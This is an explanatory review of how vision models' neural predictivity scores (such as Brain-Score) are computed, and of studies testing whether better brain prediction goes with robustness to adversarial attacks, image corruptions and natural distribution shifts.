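# Neural predictivity scores and the robustness of vision models to corrupted and shifted images

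## What do neural predictivity and robustness scores measure?

Neural predictivity measures how well the internal activity of a computer vision model predicts activity in the visual cortex. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to the model, fit a mapping from the model's activity to the recorded brain responses, and test that mapping on images they left out of the fit. Robustness is the model's ability to keep recognising objects when images differ from those it was trained on, for instance because they are noisy, blurred, drawn by hand or taken from an odd angle. Many researchers have expected models with higher neural predictivity to be more robust as well.

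The models are deep neural networks, which pass an image through a sequence of layers, each with many simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's outputs give the correct label for the object most of the time. For a given image, the outputs of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers, which researchers call the layer's activity.

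### The pathway from V1 to IT

When a monkey or a person looks at an object, signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neuroscientists call this route the ventral stream. Neurons in V1 respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small patch of the visual field. Many neurons in IT respond to whole objects or faces anywhere in a large part of the visual field.

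For decades, different specialists studied each stage of the ventral stream and built small models of it, such as models of edge detection for V1 and of texture, curvature or faces for the later areas. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) argued that the field should instead test models of the whole pathway against data from many laboratories at once. Deep networks made this practical. Engineers had trained them only to name objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, but their intermediate layers partly predicted how neurons in the ventral stream would respond, even to images the networks had not been trained on.

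### The neural score, step by step

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) provides a useful example of the procedure for V4 and IT. Monkeys held their gaze on a screen while 2,560 images appeared for 100 milliseconds each. Every image contained a single object pasted at random onto a natural background. Electrodes recorded responses at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, and the researchers averaged each site's response over a window from 70 to 170 milliseconds.

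The same images then go through the network. Researchers have to choose which layer to compare with each brain area, since the network's layers aren't labelled by area. They usually try the layers and report the one that predicts the area best. Deeper networks therefore get more chances to find a good match, and one layer may be chosen for several areas. In the network that Berrios and Deza (2022) entered in a scoring competition, described in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, a single layer was used for V1, V2 and V4, and another for IT. Kubilius and colleagues avoided the choice by building their network, CORnet-S, from four blocks that they assigned to the four areas in advance.

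A linear regression then maps the layer's activity to each recording site's response, choosing weights so that the weighted sum of the activity comes as close as possible to the response. Kubilius and colleagues fitted the weights on 90% of the images, about 2,300 of them. A layer can have far more units than that, and many sets of weights would then fit the data perfectly, including the noise. They therefore compressed the layer's activity to 1,000 numbers and used partial least squares, a form of regression, to keep only 25 directions in the activity, chosen because they vary together with the neural response.

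The fitted weights are then used to predict responses to the remaining 10% of the images. This procedure is repeated ten times with a different tenth held out, so each image is used for testing once. The score for a site is Pearson's correlation r between predicted and actual responses, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The score for the area is the median over its sites, so a few very good or very bad sites barely affect it.

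Because the regression can weight the units freely, the score measures how much of a site's response a linear readout can recover from the layer. A layer can score highly even if no single unit behaves like a neuron, or if the network uses quite different features to classify the object. The images in this dataset had no blur, noise or bad weather, so the score describes only responses to clean images.

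The same steps apply to functional MRI scans of the human brain. A lecture at Stanford describes this version, which uses about 1,000 shared photographs and a different form of linear regression.

### Correcting for noise

A neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1, and the more variable the recordings, the lower the correlation. Pospisil and Bair (2021) describe this as a bias in the usual measure of fit in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*. The remedy is to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach on these data, and divide the model's score by it.

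Suppose the predictions for one IT site correlate at 0.45 with its average responses. The researcher splits the repeated presentations of each image into two halves, averages each half separately, and correlates the two sets of averages across images. Say the result is 0.50. Each half contains only half the repeats, so the average over all of them must be more reliable than that. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists derived in 1910 for mental tests, gives the reliability of the full average:

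2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67

The noise ceiling is the square root of this number, about 0.82, and the corrected score is 0.45 / 0.82 = 0.55.

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the square root by treating each measured response as a reproducible signal plus noise. Reliability is the signal's share of the total variance. When a researcher correlates two noisy sets of measurements, noise enters on both sides, and the correlation equals that share. A perfect model reproduces the signal without noise, so noise enters on only one side, and the best possible correlation is the square root of the share. The derivation assumes independent noise and the same number of repeats for every image. The estimate also works poorly when the halves barely correlate, which is why the paper mentions datasets with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each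 as the usual setting for it.

Not everyone reports the same quantity after the correction. On Brain-Score, the main public scoring platform, a score of 1 means that the model matches the data to ceiling level (*Benchmarks*). The sample output published with Brain-Score's code has a raw value of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076. Dividing the raw value by the ceiling gives 0.276, and squaring that gives 0.076. The final score is therefore a share of explainable variance, not a correlation. On this scale, the IT site above would score 0.30 instead of 0.55 for the same fit.

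If every model's score on one dataset is divided by the same ceiling, the models' ranking doesn't change. The ceiling matters when someone compares or averages V4 and IT scores. It is also somewhat unclear what a score of 1 should mean. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, note that traditional estimates rest on reliability across trials or across subjects, which are different standards. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) reports that the similarity between two brains is typically lower than the ceiling from repeated trials within one brain. A model could therefore match one animal as well as another animal does and still score below 1.

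### Comparison without regression

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses no fitted weights. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the two patterns of activity are in a brain area, then does the same for a layer of the network. This gives two tables of differences, and the score is the correlation between them. It is high when pairs of images that produce similar activity in the brain area also produce similar activity in the layer.

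In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used RSA to compare nine networks with human IT, based on functional MRI responses to 62 object images (1,891 pairs). They also tried a version with fitted weights, because plain RSA counts all units equally. A layer that holds the right information in a small minority of its units can score well under regression but poorly under RSA. Berrios and Deza describe Brain-Score's numbers as a derivative of RSA, but Kubilius and colleagues' procedure for V4 and IT is a regression, so it helps to check which method a given "neural score" refers to.

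### What Brain-Score puts together

According to MIT's *brain score* web page, Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT and now compares models with brain activity and human choices across dozens of datasets. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Brain-Score* as a way to find out which object-recognition networks are most like the brain. It is made up of benchmarks, each with a dataset, the steps for repeating the experiment on a model, and a formula for comparing the results.

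Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, describe the platform as a large table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The columns fall into three groups:

- neural benchmarks, with subgroups for V1, V2, V4 and IT;
- behavioral benchmarks, which compare a model's choices with those of humans or monkeys;
- engineering benchmarks, which record technical properties such as accuracy on ImageNet.

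The engineering group does not enter the main score. A model gains nothing in the overall ranking from ImageNet accuracy as such.

Behavioral benchmarks also involve right and wrong answers, but they score a model on its similarity to people rather than its accuracy. In the one that Kubilius and colleagues used, 1,472 people saw an image for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects it had contained. The score is the image-by-image correlation between the human and model patterns of success and failure. A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because people make mistakes. Other behavioral benchmarks use error consistency, which measures how much two observers agree on which images they get wrong, beyond the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance.

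The main score, Brain-Score, is an average whose components have changed. In 2019 it was the mean of four scores, for V4, IT, behavior and the timing of IT responses. For 2022, Berrios and Deza list averages of the V1, V2, V4, IT and behavior scores, while Ahlert and colleagues describe a mean of one neural and one behavioral score. "Brain-Score" may therefore refer to different quantities in different studies.

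### How researchers built the robustness test sets

Most robustness scores are accuracies. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs is tested on images that differ from them in some known way, and the score is the share it classifies correctly.

| Test set | Where the images come from | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | A program alters the ImageNet validation photographs | Image quality: noise, blur, weather, digital artefacts | Object, pose, background, label |
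| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs per version, from a repeat of the ImageNet collection procedure | The individual photographs, and small details of their selection | Categories and general type of photograph |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, tattoos and other renditions | Texture, colour, material, style | Category (200 of the 1,000) and much of the shape |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 drawings from web searches | Colour and texture, almost entirely | All 1,000 categories, and the outline |
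| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs that a standard network misclassified | Difficulty: unusual settings, misleading cues | Unaltered photographs; category (200 of the 1,000) |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their homes | Viewpoint, rotation and background | Real photographs of everyday objects |

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog, frost, pixelation and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every validation photograph. Developers are not supposed to train on any of them. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the set contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. "Corruption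 robustness" here therefore means robustness to poor image quality, and a network with a high score could still fail to recognize a chair lying on its side.

The simplest ImageNet-C score is accuracy averaged over all the corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred a measure called mean corruption error. For each of the 15 corruptions, they added up a network's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that hard corruptions would not dominate the score. The mean corruption error is the average of these 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, scored 76.7. Its error on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet.

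ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, so it is more robust by absolute accuracy. But its error rate is 45% lower on clean images and only 23% lower on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed how much a network's error rises from clean to corrupted images, relative to the rise for AlexNet. By that measure, robustness had if anything declined. Later researchers similarly separated robustness from clean accuracy by measuring effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its clean accuracy predicts.

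The other five sets involve natural distribution shift, which comes from how people made, found or chose the pictures rather than from a computed distortion. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 in 2019 to match the original test set as closely as they could, so any loss of accuracy on it comes from a shift that is hard to see by eye. ObjectNet, built by Andrei Barbu and colleagues the same year, has a much larger shift. Workers followed instructions on how to turn each object, where to photograph it from and in which room, which breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings. Comparisons with ImageNet accuracy use only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories that have a counterpart in ImageNet.

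ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both show objects without the surface appearance they have in photographs. The two tests are not fully independent, because ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-A scores need more caution because the dataset contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts that network's accuracy near zero by construction. Networks similar to ResNet-50 will tend to share its mistakes, so a higher score on ImageNet-A partly reflects being different from ResNet-50.

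### Adversarial perturbations are another matter

An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an image, often invisible to people, computed to make a particular network fail. The attacker typically works out which direction to nudge each pixel's value to increase the network's error, takes a small step, and repeats, never changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. Berrios and Deza, for example, used limits from 1/255 to 10/255 of the pixel range and up to 20 steps.

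Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as an average-case measure and adversarial robustness as a worst-case one. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy over a set of corruptions that is the same for every network. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy under the most damaging change within the budget, which differs for each network. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. For example, a network can withstand random noise but still fail under an adversarial attack. ImageNet-A images are sometimes called "natural adversarial examples", but they are unaltered photographs and belong with the natural shifts.

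### Correlation across models, and changing one model

Researchers can compute both kinds of score for many networks and plot one against the other. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) calls this general practice a new research paradigm, in which researchers evaluate diverse collections of vision models against brain recordings and correlate the results with properties of the models. Each network is one data point, and the collection is called the model population. Ahlert and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

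A correlation of this kind shows whether the neural score helps to identify the more robust networks within this collection. A coefficient of 0.3 would mean that a straight line through the points accounts for 9% of the variance in robustness. The estimate is also imprecise. With 42 models, the number in Ahlert and colleagues' full comparison, a Pearson correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.55. With 88 models, the interval still runs from 0.10 to 0.48. Both calculations treat the networks as independent, but many share an architecture, a training set or even a starting point.

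The correlation also cannot identify a cause, because networks in a population differ in size, training data, design and clean accuracy all at once. Any of these differences may raise both scores together, or move them in opposite directions and hide a real link. To identify a cause, a researcher has to change one thing about a single network and measure both scores again.

Berrios and Deza did something close to this. They started from CrossViT-18, a transformer that processes each image at two resolutions, and continued its training in different ways. Adversarial training uses perturbed images with their correct labels, and rotation training uses rotated images.

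| Training of CrossViT-18 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.05 | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Rotation | 79.22 | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| Adversarial | 64.60 | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 |
| Adversarial and rotation | 73.53 | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 |

The architecture is the same in every row, so the differences come from training or from chance variation between training runs. Adversarial training alone raised all four neural scores and lowered the behavioral score, while clean accuracy fell by more than 18 percentage points. The adversarially trained versions were also more robust to adversarial attacks.

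When the experimenters used adversarial training, the neural scores and the resistance to attack both changed. This is evidence that adversarial training affects both, but not that the higher neural scores produced the resistance, since training on perturbed images would be expected to do that directly. Nobody can raise a neural score without changing something else in the network. The closest available test is to train one network to match brain recordings, give a control network the same extra training on scrambled recordings, and then test both on images that neither has seen.

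## Why were brain-like models expected to be more robust?

The expectation came mainly from work on adversarial attacks. Because people barely notice the perturbations that fool a network, many researchers concluded that networks recognise objects partly by features that people and monkeys do not use. If so, a network with more brain-like features should be harder to fool.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, cite an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks do use such features. Ilyas's team built a training set in which only features that people ignore predicted the labels, so every label looked wrong to a person. Networks trained on these images still reached fair accuracy on ordinary test images, so they must have learned something useful from patterns that people don't notice.

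It is less certain that brain-like features would make a network robust. The argument depends on neurons hardly reacting to adversarial perturbations. *Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons* (2022) reports that neurons in macaque IT are more sensitive to these perturbations than the units of adversarially trained networks. A monkey may still recognise an object in a perturbed image by combining the responses of many neurons, but a network that copied single IT neurons perfectly would not necessarily be the most robust one.

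### The first correlation with V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) tested the idea on 30 convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Most had standard ImageNet training. For each network, the researchers used regression to predict the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons from the network's activity, then measured how much of the variance in those responses the predictions explained. The neural dataset used 450 images of textures and noise patterns, not photographs of objects.

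They then attacked every network with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual step-by-step method, using three kinds of limit on the size of the perturbation. One limit allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/1020 of the brightness range, a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step scale. They kept the attacks weak because stronger ones reduce the accuracy of standard networks to near chance, leaving few differences between them to correlate with anything.

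Accuracy under attack correlated with the V1 score at r = 0.85. Three of the 30 networks had gone through adversarial training, and all three had higher V1 scores than any network without it. When Dapello and colleagues removed them, the correlation across the other 27 was still 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.87 if the networks are treated as independent. This remaining correlation is the best evidence in the early work that the link is more than a side effect of adversarial training.

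The researchers also divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, and the correlation rose to 0.94. This is evidence against the simple explanation that better classifiers score higher on both measures. The rise itself is harder to interpret, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and dividing by it moves the three adversarially trained networks even further from the rest.

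With perturbations four times as large, the correlation across all 30 networks was 0.82. The three adversarially trained networks probably account for much of this correlation, because the standard networks' accuracies were all very low at that size and so could differ little.

### Building V1 into a network

To go beyond correlation, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first block of several networks with a fixed model of V1, which they called the VOneBlock. It processes an image in three stages:

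- A bank of 512 filters responds to stripes of different orientations, widths and sizes. The researchers drew these properties from distributions measured in primate V1, and training does not change them.
- Half of the filters imitate V1's simple cells, which respond to a stripe pattern at an exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts of the pattern.
- The block adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, because real V1 responses vary by about that much from one presentation to the next.

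The rest of the network then learns to classify ImageNet in the usual way. The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. The attack column averages over several kinds and sizes of perturbation.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images (%) | Adversarial attacks (%) | ImageNet-C corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| V1 front end | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
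| Training on adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

The front end raised accuracy by almost 35 percentage points under adversarial attack and by a little over one point on corrupted images. Dapello and colleagues report an 18-point improvement in the average of the two, nearly all of it from the gain under attack. The small gain on corruptions came from noise, blur and digital artefacts, not from weather effects. AlexNet and CORnet-S also became much more resistant to attack with the same front end.

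The researchers then removed parts of the front end one at a time. Without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, to about 20%, only four points above the standard network's. But the versions with and without noise explained nearly the same share of V1 variance. Since the score is based on the neurons' average responses, two networks can have the same V1 score and very different robustness. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged this and described the relation between V1 score and robustness as far from resolved.

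Noise alone did not explain the gain either, since adding it to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full improvement. When the researchers trained the network on noisy V1-like input and switched the noise off during the attack, more than half of the gain remained, apparently because the later layers had learned more stable features.

### A second set of neurons

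Kong and colleagues tested the same correlation in 40 networks, using different V1 recordings from 166 neurons in two macaques. The analysis used responses to 6,250 images, which included natural scenes and synthetic images with similar statistics. The attacks had the same three size limits as in the 2020 study. V1 predictivity correlated with adversarial accuracy at R = 0.772, or 0.696 with another form of regression.

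The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of neurons or one fitting method. The two studies are less independent in their choice of networks, because both drew heavily on the same families, such as AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet.

Kong and colleagues suspected the reason was that networks depend too much on fine detail, which vision scientists call high spatial frequency. To test this, they showed each network 1,000 striped patches, combining ten stripe widths, ten orientations and ten stripe positions, and recorded which width produced the strongest response in each unit. For many units it was the finest, which is true of few V1 neurons.

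The score for this comparison is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of preferred frequencies. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50, and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 increase is small relative to the standard deviation of almost 0.04 between repeated samples of units.

Across all 40 networks, the frequency score correlated with adversarial accuracy (R = 0.544) and with V1 predictivity (R = 0.663). This could explain the original correlation between V1 predictivity and adversarial accuracy. A network that mostly ignores fine detail would resemble V1 more closely and would also better resist adversarial perturbations, which often exploit such detail. Kong and colleagues suggest that the visual system is itself robust partly because it ignores high spatial frequencies.

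Another explanation, proposed by Carsen Stringer and colleagues, did less well. It holds that a system becomes fragile if it devotes too much of its activity to fine differences between images. Researchers can measure this by ordering the dimensions of the activity by variance and seeing how quickly the variance falls. The speed of the fall correlated only weakly with adversarial accuracy across the 40 networks (R = 0.362). The correlation dropped to 0.159, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers chose each network's V1 layer with the other regression method. Within the same architecture, however, the adversarially trained version generally had the faster fall that the theory predicts. A property can therefore change reliably with adversarial training and still predict robustness poorly across architectures.

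### How two groups can produce a strong correlation

Of the 40 networks, 14 had some form of training for adversarial robustness and 26 had none. A correlation across all 40 could therefore come entirely from the difference between these two groups.

Suppose that V1 score and adversarial accuracy are completely unrelated among the 26 standard networks, and also among the 14 robust ones. Measure both quantities in units of their standard deviation within a group, and let the robust group's average be higher by d units on both. The groups make up 65% and 35% of the population, so the gap adds 0.65 × 0.35 × d², or 0.2275d², to the variance of each quantity. It adds the same amount to their covariance, which would otherwise be zero. The correlation over all 40 networks is then:

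r = 0.2275d² / (1 + 0.2275d²)

For d = 4, this gives 3.64 / 4.64 = 0.78, about the value that Kong and colleagues found. A plot of either group alone would show no correlation. If the groups were four units apart in adversarial accuracy but only two in V1 score, the overall correlation would still be 0.61.

This case is hypothetical, and the real networks may differ from it. The published coefficient covers all 40 networks, but the paper's supplementary table lists V1 predictivity and adversarial accuracy for each one, so a reader can calculate the correlation within each group. Results from the 27 networks in the 2020 study that had no adversarial training suggest that the correlation among standard networks would not be zero.

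Kong and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the V1 scores of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, as it did for Berrios and Deza's transformer, so even a difference that exists only between groups would reflect a real effect. But the scores stopped rising once the training perturbations reached a moderate size, although training on larger ones makes networks resistant to larger attacks. Above that size, V1 scores no longer distinguish fairly robust networks from very robust ones.

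### A test with 144 models

The broadest test of the link with adversarial robustness gave a much weaker result. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, presented at a workshop in October 2025 and published in January 2026) took 144 models from Brain-Score's collection and compared their scores on 105 benchmarks with their accuracy under attack. Most of the models were convolutional, but some were transformers or hybrids. Some had been trained adversarially, and others in ways that encouraged them to rely on shape.

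Hoak and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard package of four attack methods. Three use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries out changes and uses only the network's output. The researchers allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 brightness level out of 255. The smallest limit equals the 1/1020 used in the earlier studies, so attack size can't explain why the results differ.

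For each model, all neural benchmarks were averaged into one score, and the same was done for behavioral and engineering benchmarks. The table gives R², the share of the variance in adversarial accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Average score | Limit 0.25/255 | Limit 0.5/255 | Limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 (p = 0.0008) | 0.040 (p = 0.03) | 0.029 (p = 0.07) |
| Behavioral | 0.057 (p = 0.009) | 0.002 (p = 0.66) | 0.000 (p = 0.88) |
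| Engineering | 0.194 (p < 0.0001) | 0.074 (p = 0.003) | 0.023 (p = 0.10) |

The neural average explains at most 9% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.31), while the V1 correlation of 0.772 corresponds to 60%. For all three averages, the correlation weakens as the attack gets stronger. The engineering average explains the most variance under the weakest attack, probably because accuracy there still depends a good deal on how well a model classifies in general.

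Part of the difference from the earlier studies must come from the neural score, because they used recordings from V1 alone, whereas this study averages benchmarks for V1, V2, V4 and IT, including some from human brain scans. The studies also tested different sets of models, and the result is sensitive to which models are included. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) analysed 118 models and found that the neural average accounted for up to 13% of the variance and was statistically significant at all three attack strengths. With 144 models, it was significant at only two.

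### Which benchmarks stood out?

An average can hide benchmarks that predict robustness well, so Hoak and colleagues also correlated each of the 105 benchmarks with adversarial accuracy.

Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT had the strongest correlations under weak and medium attacks. Under the strongest attack, the highest correlation was for a V2 benchmark based on recordings of responses to texture images. Functional MRI benchmarks tended to have the most negative correlations. In the February 2025 version, the V1 benchmark from the same texture experiment had also stood out. It comes from the same research group as the V1 recordings in the 2020 study, so this part of the early finding reappeared in a larger population.

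The behavioral benchmarks that stood out used distorted silhouettes. People find an object much harder to recognise when its overall shape is broken up, but many networks recognise it almost as well as before. Models that were more human-like in this respect tended to be more robust to weak attacks. Under medium and strong attacks, behavioral benchmarks often correlated negatively with robustness.

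Nearly all engineering benchmarks correlated positively with accuracy under the weakest attack. Under the strongest attack, the best remaining predictors were tests with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and models that classified these images by shape were more robust.

Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust models rely more on shape and process texture more like people do. The shape result is fairly direct, since the tests measure whether a model follows shape or texture. The texture result needs more caution, because a model can predict V2 responses to textures well without using texture the way people do when they classify objects.

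The number of correlations is also a problem, because 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths give 315 of them. If none of the benchmarks were related to robustness, about 16 correlations would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. With 144 models, a coefficient only has to exceed about 0.16 in either direction to pass.

A strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which raises the required coefficient to about 0.31. The colour scale in the paper's chart of all the correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the strongest benchmarks probably pass even the strict test. However, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance. Benchmarks with coefficients around 0.2 deserve little weight on their own.

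The 315 tests also overlap, because they use the same models and many of the benchmarks come from the same experiment. Chance results therefore tend to appear in clusters of related benchmarks, which are easily mistaken for a meaningful pattern. The highest of many coefficients is also usually an overestimate. A fair test of the texture explanation would choose the V2 benchmark in advance and use models that were not in the original analysis.

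Hoak and colleagues also map models by their 105 benchmark scores, placing models with similar scores close together. The robust models form a tight cluster, while the others are scattered. The researchers take this as a sign that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness. But, as in the two-group problem with a single score, adversarial training could produce the same picture if it gives models similar benchmark scores and also makes them robust.

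### The dispute over the V1 front end

Hoak and colleagues excluded seven models with the V1 front end from their analysis because they could not run AutoAttack on them, a problem they attributed to altered or masked gradients. They added that earlier studies may have overestimated these models' robustness.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are a poor guide to which pixel changes will fool it. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail, but images that fool the network still exist, and another method may find them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports an example with a different kind of front end. A PGD attack of 50 steps, restarted five times, lowered accuracy by only a few percent, but an attack designed to get around the masking succeeded almost every time.

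Dapello and colleagues had taken precautions against masked gradients in 2020. They wrote the noise in a form that preserves gradients, and they averaged ten gradients at every step of the attack so that the random parts would largely cancel. Accuracy fell steadily as they allowed larger perturbations and eventually reached 0%. Taking more steps also made the attack more effective. These are standard checks, and a network with badly masked gradients would probably fail at least one of them.

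AutoAttack is also an awkward test for a network with built-in noise. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the package, describes a modified procedure for such networks that averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out one of the four attacks. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that AutoAttack did much worse against randomised networks than a simpler attack that averages over the randomness. AutoAttack's failure to run on the seven models is therefore only weak evidence that their robustness was an illusion.

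An independent experiment gives a better idea of how much protection the front end offers. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) added it to a small network and tested the network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories. They allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, the usual size for this dataset and far larger than those in the 2020 study. Under PGD, the network's accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 31.5% for an adversarially trained network with similar clean accuracy.

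Guessing would give 10% accuracy, but the same kind of network without the front end scored zero, so Su and Kempe call the robustness slight but genuine. The network with the front end kept 27.6% under AutoAttack, almost three times as much as under PGD, even though AutoAttack should have been the harder test.

Su and Kempe then replaced the V1 model with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into patterns of different sizes, and added plain random noise. One version kept 20.7% accuracy under PGD, and its clean accuracy was only about two points lower than with the V1 front end. This design used no recordings from V1. The V1 front end seems to protect networks against very small perturbations, but a close match to V1 isn't necessary for that protection and may not be the best way to get it.

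### From adversarial attacks to other image changes

None of these correlations shows that models with high neural scores handle fog, blur or drawings better. V1 score can correlate positively with adversarial accuracy, and adversarial accuracy with corruption robustness, even if V1 score does not correlate positively with corruption robustness. If the first two correlations were 0.77 and 0.4, for example, the third could lie anywhere from −0.28 to 0.89.

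The four versions of ResNet-50 show that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions can differ widely. Adversarial training gave the network a better V1 score than any standard network in the study and more than tripled its accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on corrupted images was 32.3%, compared with 38.8% for the standard version. Training on adversarial noise and stylised images greatly improved accuracy on corrupted images but barely improved it under attack.

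Changes to the V1 front end had similarly mixed effects. When Dapello and colleagues removed the filters for fine stripes, accuracy under attack fell by 3.8 points and accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.9. Removing the noise sharply reduced accuracy under attack but slightly improved it on corrupted images. The simulated simple cells mattered more for corruptions, and the simulated complex cells mattered more for attacks.

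Spatial frequency offers a partial explanation. Kong and colleagues cite Dong Yin and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise but more sensitive to low- and middle-frequency noise. Fog changes an image mostly at low frequencies, over broad areas, so a network that has learned to ignore fine detail gains no protection against fog and may lose detail it needs to recognize what is in the image.

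Researchers have since moved from V1 to later visual areas. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to match IT recordings, but they too measured robustness with adversarial attacks.

The argument from adversarial robustness is weaker still for natural distribution shifts. A network can resist an adversarial perturbation by reacting less to tiny changes, but a drawing of a chair differs from a photograph of one at almost every pixel. A chair photographed from below has different edges in different places, and V1 neurons respond to those edges. To recognise the chair, a network has to treat two very different patterns of V1-like activity as the same object. A good match to V1 doesn't show whether the network's later layers can do that.

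## Do models that predict neurons better also recognise corrupted and redrawn objects better?

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) is the most direct test. It found no statistically significant correlation between how well networks predicted V4 neurons and their accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-C. Two larger studies, one using IT recordings and the other human brain scans, did find moderate positive correlations between prediction scores and accuracy on drawings, paintings and other unusual images, but neither tested corrupted images.

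### The test with V4 neurons

Ren and Bashivan used existing recordings from three macaques, which had seen two kinds of greyscale image. The 640 naturalistic images each showed a computer-rendered object, such as a car or a face, on an unrelated natural background. The synthetic images contained curves and textures but no recognisable objects. An earlier study had generated them using AlexNet, either to activate one neuron as strongly as possible or to activate one while keeping the others quiet.

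The researchers averaged each neuron's response over 31 to 51 presentations of an image and kept only neurons with a reliability above 0.7, which left 224 for the naturalistic images and 145 for the synthetic ones. They fitted a partial least squares regression on naturalistic images alone, then used the same weights to predict responses to held-out naturalistic images and to all the synthetic images. A network could predict responses to the synthetic images well only if the fitted relation between its units and the neurons still held for images very unlike those used in the fit.

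Brain-Score assigns one layer of a network to the whole of V4, but Ren and Bashivan chose the best layer for each neuron separately. This raised the average score on naturalistic images only slightly, from 0.768 to 0.78, and did not significantly change the score on synthetic images.

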